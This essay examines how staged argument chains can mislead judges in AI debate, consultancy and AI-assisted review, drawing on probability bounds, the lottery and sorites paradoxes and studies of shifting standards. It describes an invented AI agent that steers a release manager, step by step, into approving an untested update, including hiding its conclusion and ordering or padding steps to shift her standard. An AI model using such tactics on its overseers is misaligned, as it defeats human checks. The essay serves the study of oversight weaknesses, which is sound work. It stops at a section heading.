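# Staged argument chains as a weakness of debate and AI-assisted oversight

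## How debate and AI-assisted judging work, and where a staged argument enters

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Two AI debaters argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, decides which of them wins. Debate is one of several methods that researchers call scalable oversight. In others, the judge gets a single AI adviser, a written critique, or a recommendation on each item of a checklist. Many of these methods split a claim that is too big to judge into smaller claims, called steps or subclaims, for the judge to assess.

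A staged argument puts such steps to the judge one at a time, and the judge has to accept each before hearing the next. In Plato's *Politeia* (the *Republic*), Adeimantus complains that people who argue with Socrates feel led astray a little at each step, until "these littles accumulate" and they find all their former opinions overturned, though they were right the whole time. Such arguments can also lead to good conclusions. John Aubrey's life of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, on the University of St Andrews' *Hobbes Aubrey* page, tells how Hobbes at forty came across Euclid's theorem about the sides of a right-angled triangle and swore that it was impossible. He then followed the proof back through earlier propositions until it convinced him. Like the people Adeimantus describes, Hobbes ended up with a conclusion he would have refused at the outset, but he was better off for it.

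### Why judges need help

A person can demonstrate some tasks to a machine, and can recognise when others are done well even if they can't perform them, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where a person can do neither, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and write up the most surprising one, and an expert would have trouble seeing this from the finished paper.

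The quantity of AI output is a separate problem. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI observed in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. Weak judging also does damage during training, not only in use, because developers train models partly on people's ratings. In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which soon teaches the physicist that correct answers are not worth the effort.

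In an invented example, a company requires a security test before any software update ships, and an AI agent argues that an update it has written can skip the test. Its argument has twenty steps, starting with the claims that the update changes only the layout of invoices, that the files involved contain no login code, that none of those files has caused a security fault in two years, and that the test examines only login and network code. The twentieth step is that the test would find nothing. The release manager, who is the judge, would say no if asked outright whether the update can ship untested, but she may say yes after hearing twenty steps that each seem reasonable. Whether she is right to change her mind depends on facts about the code that she has no time to check.

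### Debate with both answers announced

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater towards whatever wins. The method therefore depends on a claim that the three researchers call empirical: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

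Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer Alaska and Bali respectively, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence isn't enough to end it, since the judge felt sure after hearing Bali and might have felt sure again after hearing about the passport. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration for and against both places. If both play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about the other possible arguments.

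An analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, supports the idea. In it, a program that can perform only quick (polynomial-time) checks replaces the human judge. Working alone, the program can settle the problems in P. If one AI gives the program an answer with supporting evidence, it can settle those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If two AIs debate, the outcome depends on whether Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can answer, and so on, until the program rules for her. Given enough turns, this covers PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy.

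Later versions kept the announced answers but changed other details. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates on questions with two answers, in which the judge, also a model, weighs the entire transcript and does not have to settle on one crux. Each debater's reward depends on how strongly the judge prefers that debater's assigned answer to the other one.

In all these formats, the judge knows the proposed conclusions from the start. The release manager hears "ship it without the test" and "test it first" before any of the reasoning, so she can ask how each step supports its conclusion. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests how much this helps. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name a false digit in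 advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong guess by the judge. With four pixels the gap was wider, 85.2% against 59.7%. A classifier looking at pixels is very different from a manager listening to reasons, but in conversation, too, someone who hasn't stated a conclusion can still change it as the argument proceeds.

In ordinary debate, the remaining worry is that the manager may find the steps persuasive and reverse a correct refusal, even though she knows which conclusion they are meant to support.

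### Recursive debate

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes recursive debate, in which the debaters split a complex problem into simpler subproblems. They then pick one disputed subproblem and split that, and continue until the judge can decide what is left. Each split is a decomposition, which consists of a set of subclaims and a rule for how their truth determines whether the claim above them is true.

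Barnes and colleagues give a small example. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. To support the nine, the dishonest debater has to give smaller counts that add up to it, and claims that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater says there are four, so the next round is only about that count. To defend the five, the dishonest debater claims that there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the honest debater says there is one. The judge can now decide by checking five numbers (6, 7, 8, 9 and 10), of which only 7 is prime. The honest debater wins the round and therefore the debate, although the judge has not counted the primes up to 20. Under these rules, the judge may read earlier rounds for context but decides only the last one.

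Li and colleagues' protocol divides the work more strictly. Alice gives an answer, splits the claim into subclaims, and states whether each one is true. All parties agree beforehand on a rule for combining these statements. The simplest rule requires every subclaim to be true. Another requires only a majority. For example, a statistical assumption might count as justified if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. If Alice's statements do not yield her own answer under the rule, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim for Alice to split, and the process repeats down to a fixed depth, where the human judges a single subclaim directly. With ten subclaims at each split and three rounds of splitting, there are a thousand claims at the bottom, and the human judges one of them per debate.

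In the update example, the rule is that the update may ship untested if all twenty steps are true. Bob challenges step thirteen, which says that none of the changed files handles passwords. The manager checks and finds that Alice is right, so Alice wins and the verdict is "ship without the test." The manager was never asked to approve that verdict. Recursive debate starts from the conclusion and works down to one step, whereas a staged argument builds from accepted steps to a conclusion. The danger in recursive debate is that a correct ruling on the last subclaim can lead to a verdict the judge would have rejected, either because the rule was bad or because Bob challenged a sound step and left a faulty one alone. Li and colleagues address unlucky picks by running the debate many times, but a bad rule is harder to notice when the judge is looking only at the last subclaim.

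Irving and colleagues saw a related difficulty in long debates. They imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can keep only three neighbouring statements in mind. Such a judge may be enough in theory, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that every move is legal and counting the score at the end. They concede that people who see so little of the debate at once may judge worse. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), went further, saying that people might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts because of bias or lack of ability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the possibility that a judge verifies the right proposition but still comes away with a debater's chosen interpretation of the evidence.

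### Consultancy and AI-assisted review

In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an answer with no opponent, and the judge questions the consultant and decides when to stop. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared debate with a version in which the assigned answer is correct half of the time. They meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a person also faces a single source that may not be truthful. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a milder variant, open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it worked out itself rather than an assigned one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an earlier finding that judges agree more often with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result.

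In both experiments, the judge knows what the adviser is arguing for. Michael and colleagues show the judge both candidate answers from the start, and Elasky and colleagues show the proposed solution. The experimenters chose to do this, but an adviser in an office does not have to reveal its conclusion in advance. The agent that wrote the update can ask the release manager about invoices, then about login code, then about the history of the files, get the manager to agree twenty times, and only then mention the security test. No opponent is present to point out at step three where the questions are leading. A staged argument meets the least resistance in this setting, and results from standard consultancy do not measure its effect here because the judges in those studies knew what the adviser was arguing for.

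AI-assisted review is an everyday practice related to both. A person has to decide whether a piece of work passes, and an AI system supplies critiques, evidence or recommendations. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier findings that critiques written by models help people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied the review of default judgments, which are rulings against a party who has not responded to a claim. Reviewers checked separate requirements with an AI recommendation available. The visibility of the overall conclusion depends on the review form. If the form ends with a question about the whole, the manager who has ticked twenty boxes still has to say that the update can ship, but if the ticks trigger the release automatically, she approves it without being asked that question.

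### Acceptance after the steps and acceptance when asked outright

The effect of a staged argument is the difference between how often judges accept a conclusion after accepting the steps leading to it and how often they accept the same conclusion when someone states it outright. This difference has to be calculated separately for true and false conclusions, because a rise in acceptance means the steps helped judges if the conclusion is true and misled them if it is false.

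For example, suppose 100 updates come up for release, of which 50 can safely skip the test and 50 cannot. When asked directly, managers approve 10 of the safe ones and 5 of the unsafe ones, so 55 of their 100 decisions are correct. After twenty steps, they approve 40 safe ones and 35 unsafe ones. Their accuracy is still 55 out of 100, but they have approved 30 more unsafe updates. If the steps had raised the safe approvals to 40 and left the unsafe ones at 5, all 30 changed decisions would have been correct.

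Researchers on assisted judgement already separate their results this way. The default-judgment study counts over-reliance, where reviewers follow a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided reviewers got right, separately from appropriate reliance, where a right recommendation corrects an error they would have made. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly but produced no significant gain on those it had got wrong. Low error on false conclusions is not enough by itself, because a manager who refuses every untested release is safe from staged arguments but also rejects sound ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that some forms of help neither reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong nor improved it when the AI was right, possibly because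 the raters ignored them.

Telling the manager the conclusion "outright" could mean giving it with no argument, or giving it first and then the same twenty steps. Studies that record a judge's prior belief, meaning how probable the judge thought the answer was before any argument, use the first case as the comparison. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for about half of their judges to start from a correct general belief and half from an incorrect one, so that they could count corrections and corruptions separately. Debate came out ahead for human judges. But a change from prior belief mixes the effect of new information with the effect of the staging. To isolate the staging, an experiment has to keep the same steps and move the conclusion from the end to the beginning.

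A series of reasonable steps can lead a judge to accept a false conclusion in four main ways. First, doubts too small to stop any one step can add up. Irving and colleagues describe a simulation in which a dishonest debater chooses the random noise so that each step is plausible but the final state is extremely improbable. Second, a word can change its meaning between steps, or a link can be missing, so that individually true claims lead to a wrong answer inside a misleading framework, as Barnes and colleagues saw in their physics debates. Third, the argument can be so large that neither side can find its flaws, though both may know they exist, as *Debate update* describes. Fourth, earlier answers can influence a later one. In people, this happens through the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to something small makes a larger request easier to grant. *Written Once, Read Differently*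 (2026) reports a similar tendency in language models, whose own previous yes or no shifts their answer to a different question.

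## How small doubts add up across a chain of steps

Suppose the release manager is 95% sure of each of the agent's twenty steps, and the steps entail the conclusion, meaning that if they are all true, the update can skip the security test. Her confidence in each step does not justify being 95% sure of the conclusion. If her doubts about the steps are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is only about 36%. In the worst case, where no two steps can be false together, that chance is zero.

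### The bound

The doubt about a step is the probability that it is false, so a step at 95% carries a doubt of 5%. When the steps entail the conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if at least one step is false. The chance of that is no greater than the sum of the doubts, because the sum counts every possible failure at least once (and counts it twice if two steps fail together). With d₁ to dₙ for the doubts about n steps, this gives:

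P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the result to Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1966, and explains how the philosopher Ernest Adams built on it. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates two steps with a matchbox of length 1 that holds two matches, laid lengthwise, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. These lengths represent the probabilities of two claims. Because they add up to 1.7, the matches have to overlap by at least 0.7, and the overlap represents the probability that both claims are true. Short arguments lose little certainty under this rule. A student who is 99% sure of each of two premises has to be at least 98% sure of whatever follows from them.

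In longer arguments, the probability that every step is true depends heavily on how the doubts are related. If at most one step can be false, the doubts never overlap, and the probability is one minus the sum of the doubts. If the steps are independent, it is the product of their individual probabilities. If every step rests on the same log file and nothing else could go wrong, the steps are true or false together, and adding steps does not lower the probability.

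| Steps | Confidence in each | All true, if doubts never overlap | All true, if independent | All true, if doubts coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 30 | 98% | 40% | 55% | 98% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |

The conclusion may be more probable than these figures, since it could be true for some reason outside the argument.

The zero in the last row can happen. Suppose a scan has found login code in exactly one of the twenty files an update changes, but its report doesn't name the file. For each file, the claim that it contains no login code is 95% probable, but the probability that all twenty claims are true is zero.

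In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine use this to derive a limit on an argument's length. If each step carries a doubt of e and the conclusion depends on every step, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls to zero at about 1/e steps. The limit is a hundred steps at 99% confidence per step, fifty at 98% and twenty at 95%, so the agent's argument has already reached it.

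Adams and Levine's remedy is redundancy. They imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The claim that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 answers, so the doubts sum to ten and the bound guarantees nothing. The claim that at least 600 are Democrats would still hold if 29 of those 629 answers were wrong. A refined version of the bound divides the doubt about each of the 629 answers by 30, the fewest whose removal would break the argument. The total doubt is then about 21%, so the claim is at least 79% probable. If the errors are independent, the claim is practically certain, but Adams and Levine treat independence as an extra factual assumption that can't be derived from logic. They call arguments that are worthless without it "deceptively deductive."

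A strong case for the update would therefore give the manager several separate reasons to think it safe, so that if one were wrong, the others would still hold. Some debate rules reject arguments that lack this redundancy.

In a staged argument, the order of the questions also matters. If the manager judges each step on the supposition that the earlier ones are true, her answers multiply however the steps are related:

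P(all true) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given 1) × P(step 3, given 1 and 2) × …

If a manager answers 95% for each of twenty files, each time supposing that the earlier files are clean, the chance that all twenty are clean is 36%, with no assumption of independence. With the hidden login code, though, her answers would fall as she went. If the first ten files are clean, the eleventh has only a 90% chance of being clean, and if the first nineteen are clean, the last must contain the code. A manager who answers this way will notice the problem before the end, but one who judges each file in isolation, says 95%, and then treats the matter as settled will not.

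Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, calls this habit "quick and dirty" reasoning. Once a claim has passed some threshold, the reasoner treats it as certain unless something later forces them to give it up. Makinson accepts that people who have to manage their beliefs in their heads may need to reason this way, but thinks it foolhardy when they could track finer degrees of confidence.

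### Working backwards from a refusal

A low probability for the conclusion also sets a minimum for the total doubt about the steps. Suppose that before hearing any steps, the manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the update can safely skip the test. The twenty steps together entail that it can, so the probability that they are all true is at most 5%. If she keeps her 5% estimate, her doubts about the individual steps must add up to at least 95 percentage points.

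Suppose a manager refuses the release because she sees only a 5% chance that all twenty steps hold. If the steps are independent and equally likely, she can give each a probability of at most about 86%, because 0.86 to the twentieth power is roughly 0.05. If at most one step can be wrong, she can divide the 95 points of doubt evenly and give each step 95.25%. So a manager who approves any step she finds at least 95% likely can approve all twenty and still refuse the release without contradicting herself.

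She can consistently accept each step and reject the conclusion only if her doubts about the steps are large enough. If she gives each of the twenty steps 99%, her doubts total only 20 percentage points, so she has to give the conclusion at least 80%. If she still gives it 5%, at least one of her numbers is wrong. She can consistently give every step 95.25% and the conclusion 5%, but she would see the problem if she judged each step assuming the earlier ones were true, because her confidence in step twenty would then be only about 51%.

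### The lottery and the preface

Philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about what someone in this position should believe. Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox at a meeting in 1959 and published it in a book in 1961. Makinson quotes a later version, in which a fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. If a high probability can ever justify accepting a claim, it justifies accepting this one, and the same is true for every other ticket. But if a person who may accept two claims may also accept both together, then by combining the claims one at a time they may accept that no ticket will win, even though they know that one will.

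The preface paradox can be stated without numbers. In 1964 Makinson, then a graduate student, was reading a textbook whose author admitted in the preface that errors must remain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, the book was Raymond Wilder's *Introduction to the Foundations of Mathematics*, and its 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections. Wilder believed each statement in the book but also believed that at least one was false. In 1965 Makinson concluded that such an author "is being rational even though inconsistent." The release manager would be in much the same position if she had approved twenty items with care but knew from experience that lists of this length usually contain a mistake.

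In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven sets out three principles that conflict in the lottery paradox. The first is that it is rational to believe a claim if and only if it is rational to give it a probability above some threshold short of certainty. The second, the conjunction principle, is that if it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe that both are true. The third is that it is never rational to believe an outright contradiction. Hardly anyone wants to give up the third, so the dispute is mostly about the threshold and the conjunction principle.

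Kyburg gave up the conjunction principle and joked that people who insisted on it everywhere had "conjunctivitis." One objection is that philosophers treat a small set of plausible but incompatible claims as a problem to solve, which would be odd if incompatible beliefs were acceptable. The encyclopedia suggests Kyburg could answer that an inconsistency is tolerable when spread over a million claims but needs to be resolved in a set of four. No exact number marks where the tolerance begins, as in the sorites paradox, where no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from the rest.

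According to Douven, most later philosophers thought Kyburg's solution gave up too much and challenged the threshold instead. Dana Nelkin holds that it is never rational to believe something purely because it is statistically probable. A person with a booked flight may believe that she will be in Munich next month, even though flights get cancelled more often than lottery tickets win, because her evidence includes her plans and her receipt. Hannes Leitgeb requires that a belief's probability be high now and stay high if the person learns anything else she considers possible. This solves the lottery paradox, but what a person may rationally believe then depends on the context. A more drastic answer is to believe only what is certain. Kyburg replied that people would then have almost no beliefs about the world. Douven reports that philosophers are not close to a consensus.

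Kyburg would let the manager keep all twenty approvals and still refuse the release. Someone who keeps the conjunction principle would tell her to withdraw at least one approval if she refuses. Nelkin's view gives her a reason to withdraw an approval if she gave it only because 98% of files are clean, but not if she opened and read the file. It doesn't help with the preface either, because Wilder had real grounds for each statement in the book.

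But the manager has to decide whether to ship, and that decision depends more on how probable the conclusion is than on whether it counts as a "belief". Edgington describes two people who both believe that there won't be a storm. The one who is virtually certain takes a boat out, while the one who thinks it only more likely than not doesn't. Similarly, a 36% chance that all the steps hold is too low to justify skipping a security test, unless there is other evidence that the update is safe.

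Makinson takes a position between Kyburg and the defenders of conjunction, the rule that lets a reasoner join separately accepted claims into one. He compares using the rule to compressing a digital image. Each use loses a little certainty, but the loss is limited and calculable, so it does no harm if the original claims are certain enough and the reasoner doesn't apply the rule too often. An author who suspects errors in a book can stop believing that there are any, which would be overconfident, or cut statements until almost nothing is left. It is better to keep rechecking until the effort becomes unbearable, and then go on believing each statement while suspecting that some are wrong. A manager with no time to check the code would have to accept that inconsistency early.

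The doubt about two probable claims taken together is at most the sum of the doubts about each, but one new fact can lower a conclusion's probability from 99% to zero. Someone who assumes that the conclusion still holds after the new fact can therefore go completely wrong in a single step. Makinson mentions that an opponent in a debate might choose the fact to cause this error.

### When an implausible conclusion counts against the steps

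Someone who finds a conclusion absurd can reasonably reply that one of the steps must be wrong, even if nobody can yet say which one. If the steps entail the conclusion, then evidence against the conclusion is also evidence that at least one step is false.

The faulty step is easier to name in a short argument. If three steps entail a conclusion that the manager puts at 5%, her doubts about the steps must total at least 95 percentage points, so she must give at least one step a probability of no more than about 68%. She should be able to say which one. With twenty steps, the doubt can be spread so thinly that she has no particular objection to any of them. The encyclopedia describes an extreme case, which the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls the jumble argument. A person who admits that at least one of her beliefs is false can pick any belief, use all the others as premises, and validly conclude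 that the chosen one is the mistake. She accepts every premise but is right to ignore the conclusion.

Whether the manager should keep her 5% estimate after a long argument depends on how often she would accept an unsound one. Suppose for simplicity that the update is safe only if all twenty steps are true, and that a sound argument always passes her review. If half of all unsound arguments would also pass, a pass should raise her confidence from 5% to only about 10%. If one in twenty would pass, her confidence should rise to 51%, and if one in a hundred would, it should rise to 84%.

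Hobbes was right to accept Euclid's theorem, because a false theorem would be very unlikely to survive the checking he gave it. The release manager can't open the files. If she judges the twenty steps by how reasonable they sound, a great many unsound arguments would pass, and still more would pass if training has rewarded the agent for steps that sound reasonable. She should therefore hardly move from her 5% estimate. But if an engineer she trusts had checked all twenty steps and would have caught 99 out of 100 bad arguments, it would be stubborn to stay at 5%.

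The source of the 5% also matters. If it comes from a record of past updates, most of which turned out to need the test, it is real evidence that the argument has to outweigh. But if she said 5% because she wrongly assumed that the test examines layout files, a mistake that step four corrects, she shouldn't use the figure as a reason to doubt the other steps.

Real doubts should also affect other decisions. If the manager rejects the claim that none of the changed files handles passwords, she should be just as wary when another team relies on that claim, and she might order a review of the files. If she doubts it only when it supports a release she dislikes, she is defending her first answer.

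### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make a sound conclusion look very unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave each a probability of 50%, for a total probability of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

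According to Yudkowsky, people who reason this way make several mistakes. They estimate each stage from what they believe now, instead of assuming that the earlier stages have already gone well. For example, a Trump who had won the early contests would be a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome, so stages that look necessary may be optional. Finally, they avoid extreme probabilities. Twenty stages must each be about 99.5% likely for the whole chain to be 90% likely, but few people like to claim that much certainty, so a sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding more stages.

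In the update example, "the update changes only the layout of invoices" and "the files involved contain no login code" are nearly the same fact. If a manager is 95% sure of the first claim, she should be nearly certain of the second, assuming the first is true. If she instead gives each claim 95% and multiplies, she counts the same doubt twice. Over twenty overlapping steps, this could lower her confidence in an almost certainly safe update to 36%.

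Yudkowsky advises against this whole style of reasoning, which seems too strong. One target was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman replied that every probability was already conditional on the earlier stages, and that no alternative route looked nearly as likely as the main one. One participant in the discussion recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied stages all the time. Another defended part of the criticism, saying that with about thirty stages it is very hard to work out how much each success should change the estimates for the rest. The formula is correct, and the errors come from the numbers people put into it. A judge can avoid the worst of them by assessing each step assuming the earlier ones are true, and by being willing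 to say 99.9% when the evidence supports it.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong, so any new claim deserved doubt. This proof was also about 17 million lines long.

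Human readers could not have reliably checked an argument of that length. If referees missed an error in only one line per million, their doubts would sum to 17, and the bound guarantees nothing once the sum reaches 1. Even if the errors were independent, the chance that all the lines were correct would be about one in 24 million.

But Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step by the same fixed rules. If the program works correctly, no invalid step can get through, however long the proof is. One shared doubt about the checker therefore replaces the separate doubts about millions of lines. This is the case in the last column of the table above, with a doubt close to zero. Making the proof ten times as long would add almost nothing to that doubt.

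Several groups worked to reduce that one doubt. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted it. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, given the standard axioms of set theory. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, in which a second, independently written checker also found no errors. Rubinstein's readable account of the mathematics was still an unfinished 265-page draft. So mathematicians could be sure of the conclusion despite the long record of failed attempts, and before they had a full explanation of why it was true.

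People still had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and not something similar. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that no machine can do this for the twenty-odd lines that state what the release proves. The line about the zeta function came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already reviewed it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. Two software tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in the library.

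The release also contained its own statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. In two of them, a single strict inequality excludes zeros that would otherwise be counterexamples to the theorem. A reader has to see why "greater than" is right and "greater than or equal to" would be wrong, but that is still far less work than reading 17 million lines.

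## Changes of meaning and unsupported leaps between accepted steps

The bound on accumulated doubt applies only when the steps entail the conclusion, which requires each word to keep the same meaning throughout. If a word changes meaning or a link is missing, the release manager can be almost certain of all twenty steps, and right about every one, and the conclusion can still be false. Becoming more certain of each step won't help her, because the error is in how the steps connect.

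### The sorites paradox

The oldest puzzle of this kind is the sorites paradox. Philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek of the 4th century BC, and its name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the standard version. One grain of wheat is not a heap. If one grain isn't a heap, two grains aren't, and if two aren't, three aren't, and so on up to a million. So a million grains are not a heap. The reasoning also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain makes a heap.

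The premises are appealing because of what philosophers call tolerance. A vague word such as "heap", "bald" or "old" seems to apply equally to two things that differ only slightly. Each premise relies on tolerance once, which seems harmless, but the whole argument relies on it almost a million times.

The company's agent could do the same with the word "minor". The manager agrees that a change of 10 lines of code is minor. The agent then describes a change 26% longer, and she can't see why that should make a difference. Twenty such steps lead from 10 lines to about 1,000, which she would never have called minor if asked outright. Philosophers call this kind of staged argument, in which a speaker has to classify each case in turn, the forced march sorites.

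Most philosophers who study vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about where it is. Epistemicists hold that one premise is false because "minor" has an exact boundary, perhaps between 143 and 144 lines, though nobody can discover where it is. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, thinks the boundary depends on how people use the word, in a way too complex for anyone to work out. The theory leaves ordinary logic intact, but even its supporters admit it is hard to believe.

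Supervaluationists consider every reasonable way of making the word "minor" precise. One company might draw the line at 50 lines of code and another at 200. Some step crosses the line wherever it is drawn, so it is false that making a minor change slightly longer always leaves it minor. But which step crosses the line depends on where it is drawn, so no particular premise is false. Critics find it odd that a cut-off can exist when it isn't true of any particular point that the cut-off is there.

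Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true. In a common version, based on the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if … then" premise falls short of full truth by the amount that its second half is less true than its first. If "this change is minor" goes in twenty equal steps from completely true at 10 lines to completely false at 1,000, each of the twenty premises is 95% true. The shortfalls add up to 100%, just as twenty doubts of 5% do, and the premises no longer guarantee that the conclusion has any truth. But the manager couldn't remove these shortfalls by investigating, because she may already know everything about the code. Critics ask what a degree of truth is, and what could justify one number over another. A change can also be minor in length but not in what it affects, so it may be unclear which of two changes is more minor.

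Contextualists think that each answer can be right when the speaker gives it, but that the answers can't be combined, because the standard shifts between answers. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, describe people who will call an age of exactly 65 old when they consider it alongside 65 and a day, but middle-aged when they consider it alongside an age one day short of 65. On Raffman's account, a speaker on a forced march eventually switches to the other category, and at that moment she also becomes inclined to reclassify some of the cases just before the switch. Critics object that this describes how speakers behave and doesn't resolve the abstract paradox, but behaviour is what matters for a study of judges.

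On any of these views, the manager would be right to refuse the 1,000-line change, even though she can't identify the step where the argument went wrong. She should trust that refusal more than her agreement at step twelve, because the end of the series is a clear case, unlike the middle.

The manager shouldn't refuse every long chain for this reason. Euclid's proofs rely on "equal", and if each item in a series equals the next, the first equals the last, however long the series is. The same isn't true of "nearly equal", so she has to check whether the relation between steps would still hold after twenty repetitions. The company could also replace the vague word with a number. Defining "minor" as fewer than 50 lines sets an arbitrary cutoff, but it prevents the agent from applying the word to larger changes.

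### Standards that move during a series

Experiments confirm that people's standards shift as they work through a series, though not always in the direction that would help a dishonest agent. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, about half the dots came from the blue half of the range. For some students, that share then fell in stages to 6%. By the last 200 dots, these students were calling some shades blue that they had called "not blue" at the start. The other students, for whom the share stayed at about half, kept the same standard.

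The researchers tried to remove the effect by telling students that blue dots would definitely become rarer, asking them to answer consistently, and offering $10 to the five most consistent. The shift was smaller among students offered money but did not disappear under any of these conditions. A sudden drop in blue dots had the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer of the in-between shades blue.

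The effect also appeared in judgements more like the release manager's. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another study, participants played members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. Those who saw fewer and fewer clearly unethical proposals began to reject more of the ambiguous ones.

A long run of harmless steps might therefore make the manager stricter, because a doubtful step looks worse among good ones. An agent that wanted her to accept a doubtful step would do better to surround it with weaker ones, so that it looks strong by comparison. But the experiments support this only by analogy, because the dots and proposals did not form an argument and no answer depended on an earlier one.

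Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback can reverse the shift. When people learn after each answer whether they were right, they become more reluctant to put an ambiguous case in the rare category. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review later work in which the widening is often weak or missing. People who watched for road hazards or looked for abnormal blood cells without feedback did not reliably widen their standard. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports a small widening for psychiatric symptoms. A person judging an AI system's argument seldom finds out whether she was right about a step, so her standard is more likely to widen than to narrow, though perhaps not by much.

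The order of the cases matters too. In one experiment in *Violation of Leggett–Garg Inequality in Perceiving Cup-like Objects and Cognitive Contextuality*, participants saw a series of objects of different widths, and whether they called a given object a cup depended heavily on the order. An agent that chooses the order of its steps may therefore influence where the manager sets the boundary of a category.

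### A meaning chosen after the challenge

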